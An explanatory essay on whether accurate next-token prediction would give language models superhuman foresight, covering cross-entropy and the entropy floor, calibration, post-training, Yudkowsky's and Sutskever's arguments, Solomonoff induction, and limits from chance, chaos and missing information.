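# Does accurate next-token prediction imply superhuman foresight?

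## What next-token prediction is and what is claimed for it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. Developers train it on a huge amount of writing, mostly from the web, adjusting it to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. This is called next-token prediction, and it is the first stage of training for the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

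People disagree about how much a network has to learn to predict the next token well. It may need only the patterns of language, such as which words go together and how a recipe or legal contract is usually organized. But text also records what happens in the world, so a good enough predictor might have to model the world, and might then forecast elections, wars and experimental results better than any person. Foresight here means giving well-calibrated and informative probabilities to events that happen after all the text the model has been given. Whether accurate text prediction implies superhuman foresight depends a good deal on how accuracy is measured.

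### Tokens and the training objective

A token is a piece of text, which can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, OpenAI's guide to its program for splitting text, shows "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!".

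At every position in a training text, the network assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the training program looks up the probability of the token that actually came next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The cross-entropy loss at one position is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true token. If the true word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms); if it is "that", the loss is 2.53 nats. The program averages the losses over a batch of text and adjusts the network's weights to lower the average. Because the next token in the text serves as the label, nobody has to label the data by hand.

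Many kinds of knowledge help lower this loss. Jurafsky and Martin point out that predicting the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" takes arithmetic, and that predicting the name at the end of a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* takes knowledge of literature. A network trained only in this way is called a base model.

Training a model to predict the next token also trains it to assign probabilities to whole texts, because the probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the next-token losses add up to the loss on the entire sequence. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a particle-physics paper, sets out this equivalence for any next-token model. A model with perfect next-token probabilities would therefore also have perfect probabilities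 for entire articles.

### The entropy floor and the excess loss

No model can get the loss down to zero, because writers are not fully predictable. Suppose that for any given opening there is a true distribution *p* over the next token, reflecting all the ways in which people would go on and how often they would choose each. Write *q* for the model's distribution. The expected loss is

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_w p(w)\ln q(w)$$

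and adding and subtracting ln *p*(*w*) inside the sum splits it in two:

$$H(p,q) = \underbrace{-\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w)}_{\text{entropy floor}} + \underbrace{\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}}_{\text{excess loss}}$$

The entropy floor doesn't depend on *q*, so changing the model can't change it. Minimising the expected loss is therefore the same as minimising the excess loss, as *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) observes. The excess loss, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the best possible solution is the true distribution. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states this result as a proposition, and adds that real training can't be expected to reach the true distribution because of limits on the data, the optimisation and what a network can express.

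For a text that records the tosses of a fair coin, the lowest expected loss a model can achieve is ln 2, or 0.693 nats per toss. A model that gives heads and tails 50% each achieves this. A model that gives heads 90% and tails 10% has a loss of 0.105 when heads comes up and 2.303 when tails does. Its expected loss is the average of the two, 1.204, which is 0.511 above the minimum. The 90/10 model can score below the minimum on a short run, such as 0.105 per toss on three heads in a row, but over many tosses no model averages less than 0.693.

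We know *p* for the coin but not for real text. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that we therefore can't tell from the loss on a single word how much of it is excess. A loss of 2.3 nats might mean that the model missed something obvious, or that the writer had ten equally likely ways to go on. This is a problem for forecasting, because a surprising event raises the loss by the same amount whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

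The floor also depends on how much text the predictor is given. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) writes the floor as a conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the next token given the tokens before it. If the earlier text contains a relevant clue, the floor is lower, and a model that doesn't use the clue has a larger excess above it.

Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. For a fair coin, a model that gives each side a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, the number of sides, while the 90/10 model has a perplexity of 3.33. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل*, an Arabic press report from November 2026, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies adopt cross-entropy or perplexity as a common yardstick for pacing safety work.

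### Right guesses and right probabilities

People often use "accurate prediction" to mean both accuracy and calibration, but the coin example shows that they are different. Accuracy is how often the model's top guess turns out to be the next token. Calibration is how well its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives outcomes an 80% probability, about 80% of them happen. The 90/10 model always guesses heads and is right half the time, as is the 50/50 model if forced to choose. The 0.511-nat difference in their loss therefore comes entirely from the 90/10 model's misplaced confidence.

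Calibration isn't enough for foresight either. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins and, before each toss, a text records which kind was drawn. A model that ignores this record and always gives heads a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, because half the tosses come up heads, but its predictions are useless. The record makes the result of each toss certain, so the loss floor is zero and the model's entire loss of 0.693 per toss is excess. The definition of foresight therefore requires probabilities to be informative as well as calibrated, and cross-entropy penalizes a model for missing either one.

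There is some reason to expect a base model to be calibrated without anyone training it for calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that is right only 60% of the time on the questions where it is 70% confident. Lowering its confidence to 60% on those questions would reduce its loss (by about 0.02 nats per question, if each has just two possible answers), and long training to minimize the loss should find such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They assume that training finds the easy adjustments, and support this with partial proofs and an experiment.

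Nakkiran and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same ("Paris" and "It's Paris"), and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They did this on four sets of questions, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned at length first. Their explanation is that a model can only correct its confidence if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. The results make calibrated forecasts of next year's events more plausible, but the experiment didn't test such forecasts, because all the questions already had answers.

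### Base models and the products built on them

A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant or a problem solver. Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses, still using cross-entropy loss. In alignment, people mark which of two responses they prefer, and the model learns to produce the preferred kind through reinforcement learning or a similar method. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different outputs, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely.

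Today's products have all been through something like this. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" after the prediction stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company's reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. The newest systems give users less access to the underlying predictor. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), users of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, cannot switch off its reasoning, and Anthropic tells developers to leave out the usual settings for sampling tokens. The same guide gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Later events are in the future relative to its training, but the model could look them up with a search tool, so a fair test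 of foresight has to prevent that.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes post-training that starts from the base model and penalizes drift away from it. The paper argues that, under this penalty, post-training amounts to shifting probability among outputs the base model could already produce. If so, whatever foresight an assistant has must come largely from pretraining. This inference is weaker if a developer loosens the penalty, because the model can then move further from the base model.

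*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback make calibration worse even when accuracy improves. One cause is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any answer format they tried. The problem seems to come from the choice of reward, because a different reward can improve calibration. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state their confidence along with their answers. To the usual reward for a correct answer they added a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse in their tests, while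 their method improved it and kept accuracy strong.

A deployed model gives two kinds of probability. It assigns a probability to each token, which the prediction loss measures, and it writes a probability, itself a series of tokens, when someone asks how likely an event is. The two need not agree, and a low loss on text is direct evidence only about the token probabilities.

### The claim and its four steps

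Some argue that predicting text accurately enough would require superhuman foresight. The wording of a social media post written a year from now will depend on who has won an election by then, what food costs and which scandal people are joking about, so predicting it very well would require superhuman models of politics and economics. Predicting the results section of a physics paper that nobody has written yet would require a better knowledge of physics than physicists have. On this view, a model's abilities aren't limited to those of the people who wrote its training text, because predicting what a person will write can be much harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, are the best-known proponents of similar arguments.

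The claim packs together four steps, and each can fail separately.

1. **Reward:** the training objective rewards foresight, so that a model which forecasts events better gets a lower loss.
2. **Learning:** training actually produces this foresight in real networks, with finite data and computing power.
3. **Elicitation:** people can draw the foresight out of the model and use it.
4. **Agency:** the resulting system behaves as an agent, choosing actions for their expected effect on the world.

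How much training rewards foresight depends largely on how many tokens require knowledge of the future to predict. If a post opens with "After the government fell on Tuesday", a model needs foresight to predict those words, but it can use them to predict the rest of the post without foresight. The reward for foresight therefore comes only from the few tokens that break the news. It may still be large in total because there is so much text, but most of the reduction in loss comes from grammar, style and facts already on record.

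The doubt about learning is that a network may make those easier reductions in loss and then stop improving long before it has to understand politics to reduce the remaining excess loss. Training text is also usually out of date order, so a network predicting a post from 2024 may already have trained on articles from 2025 about how things turned out, in which case hindsight lowers its loss.

Eliciting a forecast is difficult even with a perfect next-token predictor. If the predictor is given the start of a newspaper column about a coming election, the correct continuation is what the columnist would write, including any mistakes. Getting the model's own expectation requires either a text whose next words depend on the event rather than on someone's opinion of it, or post-training that makes the model report its own expectation. The evidence on calibration shows that post-training can distort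 the probabilities the model gives.

Agency is the easiest of the four to separate from the others. A weather model forecasts rain without acting on the forecast, and someone can accept that text prediction yields excellent, usable forecasts while denying that a predictor pursues goals. If a deployed system forecasts better than the best human forecasters, it has foresight, but that alone would not show that next-token prediction produced the skill, because post-training and search tools may have contributed.

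## The argument that predicting text has no human ceiling

Yudkowsky's 2023 post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that predicting a particular text can take more intelligence than producing it (GPT is OpenAI's name for its line of language models). The post is the best-known reply to people who doubt that a text predictor could outdo humans, because humans wrote the text. These doubters often think that a network that predicted its training data perfectly would only have matched the people who wrote it, and would have nothing left to learn. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. He thinks this task keeps getting harder past the level of the smartest person who ever posted there.

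### Texts that are harder to predict than to write

His clearest example is a list of numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer can pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97". The predictor sees 8633 first and has to find 89. This is tedious with small primes, and with primes hundreds of digits long, no known method would let an ordinary computer do it in a reasonable time. If the writer put the primes first, the predictor would only have to multiply.

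A hash function scrambles text into a short string of characters. Running it is quick, but reversing it is practically impossible. Someone who posts a hash followed by the original text only had to run the function, but a predictor reading from left to right has to reverse it to predict the text. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes up examples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network could produce any valid pair, so it could choose the text and then compute the hash. Next-token training instead scores a model on the pair that somebody actually posted.

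Yudkowsky also notes that scientists read their results off an instrument, while a model predicting the results section has to anticipate them. A reporter writes down what happened on Tuesday, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen on Monday. A person can misremember a date without effort, but predicting which wrong date they will give takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a character's mistakes without being prone to them. He also points out that people spend hours on texts that GPT-4 has to predict with perhaps 200 serial steps of computation per token.

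Of these cases, the results sections and the news reports are the ones relevant to foresight. The number 8633 determines its own factors, so the entropy floor for the factors is zero and all of a model's loss on them is excess. With a news report, some unknown part of the loss is the entropy floor. The primes and hashes show that a model could predict text better than humans can, but it would do so through more computation, without having to foresee any event.

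### A disease nobody understands

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (AGI Friday newsletter, 2026) gives an example it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors are writing up patients who have a new disease. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later spikes a fever, and the doctors record this without understanding what is happening. A model that has to predict what follows the cough will do better if it has worked out something about the disease.

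For example, suppose each record gives the weekday of the patient's last contact with bats and the weekday when the fever began. In 90% of cases the fever begins five days after contact, and the other 10% are spread evenly over the remaining six days of the week. No doctor has noticed this pattern. A predictor that hasn't learned it either, and gives each weekday a probability of 1/7, has a loss of ln 7, or 1.946 nats. A predictor that has learned it, and gives the seven days their true probabilities, has an average loss of 0.504 nats. The training objective rewards learning the pattern, because doing so saves 1.442 nats per record. The predictor can then predict the likely day of a new patient's fever when the patient's own doctor can't, which is a limited form of superhuman foresight.

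The reduction in loss is easy to overlook because it averages only 0.003 nats per token over a 500-token record, but training still adjusts the weights in response to the loss at the tokens where it arises. The reduction also doesn't prove that the network has anything like a theory of the disease, since a table of seven weekday pairs would achieve the same 1.442 nats. AGI Friday's author thinks that a network pushed towards ever better predictions must at some point build a world model, but a theory reduces the loss more than the table does only when the records vary, for instance when some give dates instead of weekdays or when a drug lengthens the delay.

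Yudkowsky and Soares describe the training step in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, a medical report says that a patient became confused and shaky on the third day, and the model must predict the next word, which describes the level of ammonia in the patient's blood. The doctor only had to copy down this lab result. The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%. The next word is "normal", so training adjusts every weight slightly to make "normal" more likely.

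The other example in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* is the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night without discovering the laws that govern its motion. A model predicting the entries in his journal would lower its loss by working out when Mars would appear to reverse direction across the sky. Brahe's ignorance of those laws doesn't limit how much the model could improve. I find this the most convincing of the examples, because predicting the next entry really does mean predicting the future, and the positions follow a short law. But it is also an easy case, because few things people want to forecast are as regular as the motion of Mars.

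### Text as a shadow of the world

Yudkowsky credits Sutskever with a short version of the same idea, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained it at more length to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the day after GPT-4 came out. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls text "a projection of the world" and argues that a network which compresses it well enough must learn some representation of whatever produced it. His example is a detective novel. On the last page the detective is about to name the culprit, and predicting that name well requires understanding the plot.

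The detective novel example shows that predicting text can require reasoning, but it is a poor guide to forecasting. A novelist chooses the culprit and then plants clues, so a careful reader can work out the answer. No one arranges the evidence about next year's election this way, so it may not be enough to predict the winner.

Cleo Nardo, a writer on the forum LessWrong, extended the point in response to a suggestion that a language model only needs to model the people who write the internet. Nardo argued that those people react to everything around them, so it is better to think of the whole universe as the author, with humans as the part of it that types. For example, if the training text includes games between chess engines, a model that played chess as well as the engines would have a lower loss, even though a person typed up the moves. Nardo didn't claim that a language model could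 learn to play that well.

The 2024 New Savanna blog post *How far can next-token prediction take us?* objects that Sutskever conflates the world with people's ideas about it. Because text comes from human minds, it argues, a model of text can at best approximate how people think about the world. This objection is strong for columns and essays but much weaker for Brahe's journal, where the numbers depended on where Mars was, whatever Brahe believed about planets. How much a predictor can learn about the world beyond what people believe therefore depends on how much of the text is measurement and record.

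Sutskever gave a second argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. Someone could ask a network that has learned only from ordinary people what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, a network that understands why people behave as they do could extrapolate to an answer. He thought this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

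This is a proposal about elicitation, and it is weaker than the argument about shadows. It has the same problem as the newspaper column about an election, because a perfect predictor would continue the prompt with a human author's idea of wisdom. To extrapolate as Sutskever hoped, the network would have to treat the prompt as evidence that the writer really is wiser, and minimizing the loss on existing text does little to train it to do so.

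### Compression and Solomonoff's ideal predictor

Sutskever's talk of compression refers to an exact equivalence between predicting and compressing. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain how arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. In their example, the text is "AIXI", and the letter A has a probability of 0.45, so it gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. The coder then divides that interval among the possible second letters, and I, which has a probability of 0.6 after A, gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After the last symbol, the width of the remaining interval equals the probability the model gave to the whole text. Any number inside that interval identifies the text to someone who has the same model.

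Picking out a stretch of width *w* takes about −log₂ *w* binary digits, which is the model's total loss on the text, measured in bits. A fair coin toss, for example, takes one bit. Lower loss therefore means a smaller file, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that how well the method compresses depends almost entirely on the quality of the model's probabilities. Anyone with a compressor can also build a predictor that favours whichever continuation adds least to the file.

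Delétang and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures leave out the size of the model. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9%, but counting the model's weights brought the total to 14 times the original size. That ratio would fall if the same model were used to compress more text. The equivalence guarantees that a good predictor gives short codes, but the predictor itself may not be a compact theory of what it predicts.

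Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s what the best possible general predictor would look like. It considers every predictor that someone could write as a computer program and takes a weighted average of their predictions, with shorter programs weighing more. A program *q* of length ℓ(*q*) bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), and the probability of a text *x* is

$$S(x) = \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,q(x)$$

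None of the terms is negative, so *S*(*x*) is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

Over a text of any length, then, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of any given program by at most the program's length in bits. In the disease example, knowing the five-day delay reduces the loss by 1.442 nats, or 2.08 bits, per record. If a program that uses the delay to predict the records is 5,000 bits long, then after about 2,400 records Solomonoff's predictor is certain to have a lower total loss than an otherwise identical program that guesses the weekday, even if no doctor has ever understood the disease.

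A second guarantee concerns the probabilities themselves. Suppose a *k*-bit program computes the true probabilities of a random sequence of bits. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states Solomonoff's result that the squared gaps between his predictor's probabilities and the true ones add up, over an infinite sequence, to at most about 0.35*k* on average, plus a constant. Because the total is finite, the gaps must shrink towards zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that such results extend to predicting several steps ahead. The predictor converges on the true probabilities, so even it can't get below the entropy floor.

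No computer can run this predictor, because it averages over infinitely many programs and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) cites a proof by Solomonoff that any other predictor that meets the same error bound is also incomputable.

Even the ideal predictor has a weakness that matters for forecasting, because its guarantee covers the sequence as a whole. Bauwens and Kuznetsov study its errors on selected bits, such as those that a simple rule determines completely while the rest of the sequence is complicated. In their example of sorting films into black-and-white and colour, the rule is simple, but the standard error bound also counts the complexity of the films. They prove that for some rules the errors on the selected bits add up without limit,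 though very slowly. The squared errors have a finite total, but the best bound they found for general rules grows exponentially with the length of the rule. Tokens that report new events are also a small selection from a complicated sequence. Prior text rarely determines them completely, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but it is a reason not to assume that excellent average prediction means excellent prediction of the few tokens one cares about.

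### What the objective rewards and what a network learns

In a reply to Yudkowsky, the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit agrees that the difficulty of predicting internet text doesn't stop at the human level, but he rejects much of the reasoning. Yudkowsky also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's training task is harder than being a human, which Kulveit disputes. Human brains learn partly by predicting their next sensory input, and that task is just as open-ended, since doing it perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe. Kulveit gives the example of a friend who analysed particle collisions for the discovery of the Higgs boson, which takes a predictive model of an enormous number of collisions and of the machinery that records them.

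The blogger Scott Alexander draws the same parallel in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), but he uses it to argue that training by prediction doesn't prevent real thought, in brains or in networks. Kulveit's use of the parallel counts more against the claim about foresight, because if an open-ended prediction task were enough to produce unlimited foresight, people would already have it.

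Kulveit also objects that the minimum of a loss function is a poor guide to what a limited system will reach. People who try hard to predict winning lottery numbers don't get good at it, even though the reward for success would be huge. A network with limited capacity may predict a person's systematic errors most efficiently by reproducing the reasoning that leads to them, which is imitation, and predicting their random errors may never be worth the capacity it would take. A commenter on the reply gave the example of a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly means breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is extremely hard, but a trained player that wins a third of the time has still learned nothing remarkable.

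In the hash example, a model that is halfway to reversing the function predicts the plaintext no better than one that hasn't started, so training can't improve it gradually. The disease example is more promising, because a rough idea of the delay already lowers the loss and a better idea lowers it further.

Yudkowsky's defenders answer that his post never needed the claim about the minimum that Kulveit attacks. In the comments, one of them argues only that the text-prediction objective still rewards improvement after a model reaches human ability. Kulveit doesn't dispute this narrower claim, and it is enough to refute the view that models must stop at the human level because humans wrote the data. Another commenter reports that some skilled Google engineers held that view until they heard the hash example. A later reviewer faulted the post's title because the post shows that GPT's training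 task is prediction and then concludes that GPTs themselves are predictors. The reviewer added that the question had become academic by 2024 because developers were adding so many other kinds of training.

The defence succeeds if read narrowly, but it leaves open how a network gets its predictions. Another commenter suggested having the same model forecast a news story in two ways, by predicting the outcome directly and by predicting a person who reasons about the outcome step by step. If the second works better, part of the model's skill comes from copying human reasoning. Such a model could become very useful while its forecasts stayed close to a careful person's. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves treat it as a separate question whether present architectures, training methods and data are enough for a model to surpass the people it learned from.

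The argument establishes only the first of the four steps, reward, and for foresight it does so conditionally. Human authorship doesn't limit what lowers the loss, and if earlier text holds clues that people have missed about a later event, a model that uses them will predict better. The examples can't show how many such clues exist for wars, elections and prices. Whether a model would learn to predict this well remains an empirical question. Sutskever's imaginary sage is only a suggestion for elicitation, and the argument has no bearing on whether a predictor would act as an agent.

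## What even a perfect predictor of text could not foresee

A text predictor can foresee an event only to the extent that the preceding text contains clues to it. Even a predictor with no excess loss might be unable to predict who will win the next election, because chance, chaos and missing information limit what it can foresee. A real network may also lack the computing power to work out an answer that the text determines.

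### Chance

If the text so far favors neither candidate in a two-way election, a perfect predictor gives each a 50% chance. Someone who knows nothing about either candidate might do the same. The predictor can do better only on questions where the true probability differs from the one a person would give, and even there its advantage can be small.

A perfect predictor could have superhuman foresight and still need a long contest to show it. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70% and a good human forecaster puts it at 60%. The perfect predictor's expected Brier score is 0.21 and the human's is 0.22 (lower is better). The human scores better when the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The contest would need more than 300 independent questions like this one for the expected gap to be twice its standard error.

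### Chaos

Some systems follow fixed rules but become unpredictable over time because small measurement errors keep growing. In a simple example, someone picks a random number between 0 and 1. At each step, they double the number, drop the whole-number part, and write "high" in a diary if the result is at least a half and "low" if it isn't. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each diary entry depends on a new digit of the starting number. Anyone who knows only the first eleven binary digits can predict the first ten entries with certainty, but can do no better than 50% on each later entry.

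Reading the diary doesn't help predict the next entry, because past entries reveal only digits the process has already used. The entropy floor is therefore 0.693 nats per entry, the same as for a fair coin, although nothing random happens after the start.

More generally, suppose errors double every *τ* days. If the first measurement is off by *δ*, and a forecast stops being useful once it is off by Δ, the forecast lasts for

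$$T = \tau \log_2\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

days. The horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely buys about ten doublings, or twenty days. A millionfold improvement buys forty days, and adding a whole year would take an improvement of about 10^55. A constant doubling time is probably generous for the weather, because errors in small features such as single storm clouds grow faster than errors in large ones.

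Most text also describes the world only crudely. "A cool, cloudy morning" fits a huge number of atmospheric states, which soon lead to different weather. Beyond the forecast horizon, a perfect predictor can still use long-run frequencies, such as how often it rains in July. Its probabilities therefore remain calibrated, but they are no more informative than an almanac.

### How far anyone has predicted social outcomes

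Nobody has measured a doubling time for errors in election forecasts, so it isn't clear how far the mathematics of chaos applies to society. But small differences can grow there too, as when one person shares a post and their followers share it again. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) asked how much of a tweet's success anyone could predict before it starts to spread. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for. An R² of 0 is no better than predicting the average every time, and 1 is perfect.

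The best model in "Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems" explained less than half of the variation in how widely tweets spread, even though it had information that forecasters rarely get, such as how far identical content had already spread. An earlier model by Bakshy and colleagues had an R² of about 0.34. Its predictions matched the average spread of each kind of tweet almost exactly, but it couldn't pick out the individual tweets that would spread widely.

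These results could just mean the models were poor. To check, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they could assume perfect knowledge of the system in advance. Prediction was much better under that assumption. But even a small error in estimating the quality of the thing being shared, or slight variation in quality from one item to the next, substantially lowered the limit on accuracy. They concluded that the practical limit is probably close to what their model had already achieved. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how closely the simulation resembles Twitter.

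Prediction becomes much easier once a post has begun to spread, because early success tends to bring more success. *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents* (2011) describes how people's influence on each other makes an outcome harder to predict beforehand but can make it easier to predict very early in the process. This matters for text predictors because much writing about an event appears while the event is under way. An article that opens with a film's record first weekend makes the film's later box office fairly easy to predict, but a model that does well on such articles may still be unable to predict which films will succeed before they open.

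The Fragile Families Challenge tested how accurately ordinary lives can be predicted. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families with a fifteen-year-old child, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The teams had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also had the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored their predictions for families whose outcomes they hadn't seen.

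The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression on four variables did only slightly worse. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best of them were to the actual outcomes. For eviction, layoffs and job training, the large errors were for families that experienced the event, because the models had mostly learned that these events are uncommon.

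This is strong evidence that the task was hard, but it doesn't show how much of the error was unavoidable. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the expected squared error into two parts. Write *Y* for the outcome, *X* for everything the forecaster has measured and *f*(*X*) for the prediction. Then

$$E\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

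The irreducible error, which corresponds to the entropy floor, is how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. The learning error, which corresponds to the excess loss, is how far the predictions are from the average for such people. An R² of 0.2 means that the irreducible error is at most about 80% of the variation. The true figure could be lower, because the teams had only 2,121 training cases for grades, and even if every variable were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2^12,942 possible kinds of child. The Challenge also took place in 2017, before teams could use a large language model's knowledge of how families and schools work.

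Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, choosing many of the children because the best algorithm's predictions for them were far off. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a happy and stable childhood. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15, but his reported average was 1.75 because he was attending an online school from the basement and playing video games during the term the grades came from. These events happened after the data collection ended, so no method could have found them in the data.

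Another child, Lola, did much better than predicted, with an average of 3.75 instead of 3.04. When she was small, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning. Researchers could have recorded this at the time, but it wasn't in the data.

### What the text leaves out

Writers also leave out most of the circumstances in which they write, including their own intentions. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, turns this into a question about sufficient statistics. A statistic is sufficient if, once you know it, the rest of the data tells you nothing more about the thing you want to know. Let *X*ₜ₊₁ be the next token, *X*≤ₜ the text so far, and *Z*ₜ everything else that bears on the next token, such as the facts of the case and what the writer wants. The text is sufficient when

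$$I(X_{t+1};\,Z_t \mid X_{\le t}) = 0$$

Here *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much learning *Z*ₜ would reduce uncertainty about the next token, given the text. When *I* is above zero, even a perfect text predictor has to average over the circumstances that fit the text.

Corielli shows the effect with a sequence of zeros and ones that has two hidden states. In one state the digits alternate, and in the other each digit is a fair coin toss. The coin will sometimes produce an alternating run by luck. If such a run makes the alternating state 90% likely, the perfect predictor gives a 95% probability that the next digit will alternate too (90%, plus half of the remaining 10%). But if the coin is producing the digits, the true chance is 50%. More training or a larger network wouldn't help, because the predictor already makes the best possible use of the text.

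Corielli describes this predictor as overconfident, which is true in the unlucky case but misleading about its overall record. Among all the runs that make the alternating state 90% likely, the next digit alternates 95% of the time, which matches the probability the predictor assigns, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it can't see the hidden state, and someone who could would have an average loss about 0.13 nats per digit lower at this point in the sequence.

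One remedy is to give the predictor more evidence, such as a search result or a human check. Suppose a signal reports the hidden state correctly 80% of the time, and it reports the coin. The probability of the alternating state falls from 90% to 69%, so the wrong state is still more likely. With a signal that is right 95% of the time, the probability falls to 32%. Corielli proves that the signal reverses the odds only if its reliability exceeds the probability the predictor gave the wrong state, here 90%, and that only a perfectly reliable signal removes the problem. The model must also have learned what the signal means. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, doesn't help because it adds no information about the hidden state.

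An event may depend on something public text does not reveal, such as a minister's private decision to resign. If the minister keeps giving the usual interviews, even a perfect predictor of public text can do little better than quote the rate at which ministers in that position resign. The minister's husband, however, may know the date. Missing information can therefore leave the predictor with less foresight than some people have, unlike chance, which limits everyone.

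### Answers that take too much computing

The ideal predictor can factor large numbers and reverse hashes, but a real network can fail at these tasks even though the text determines the answer. It can also fail at a yes-or-no question. For example, the definition of π determines whether its 10^30th decimal digit is even, so the entropy floor is zero. A machine that can't calculate the digit should still assign a probability of 50%. Its loss is then 0.693 nats, all of it excess, and nobody could tell from that one question whether the answer was random or the machine just couldn't calculate it.

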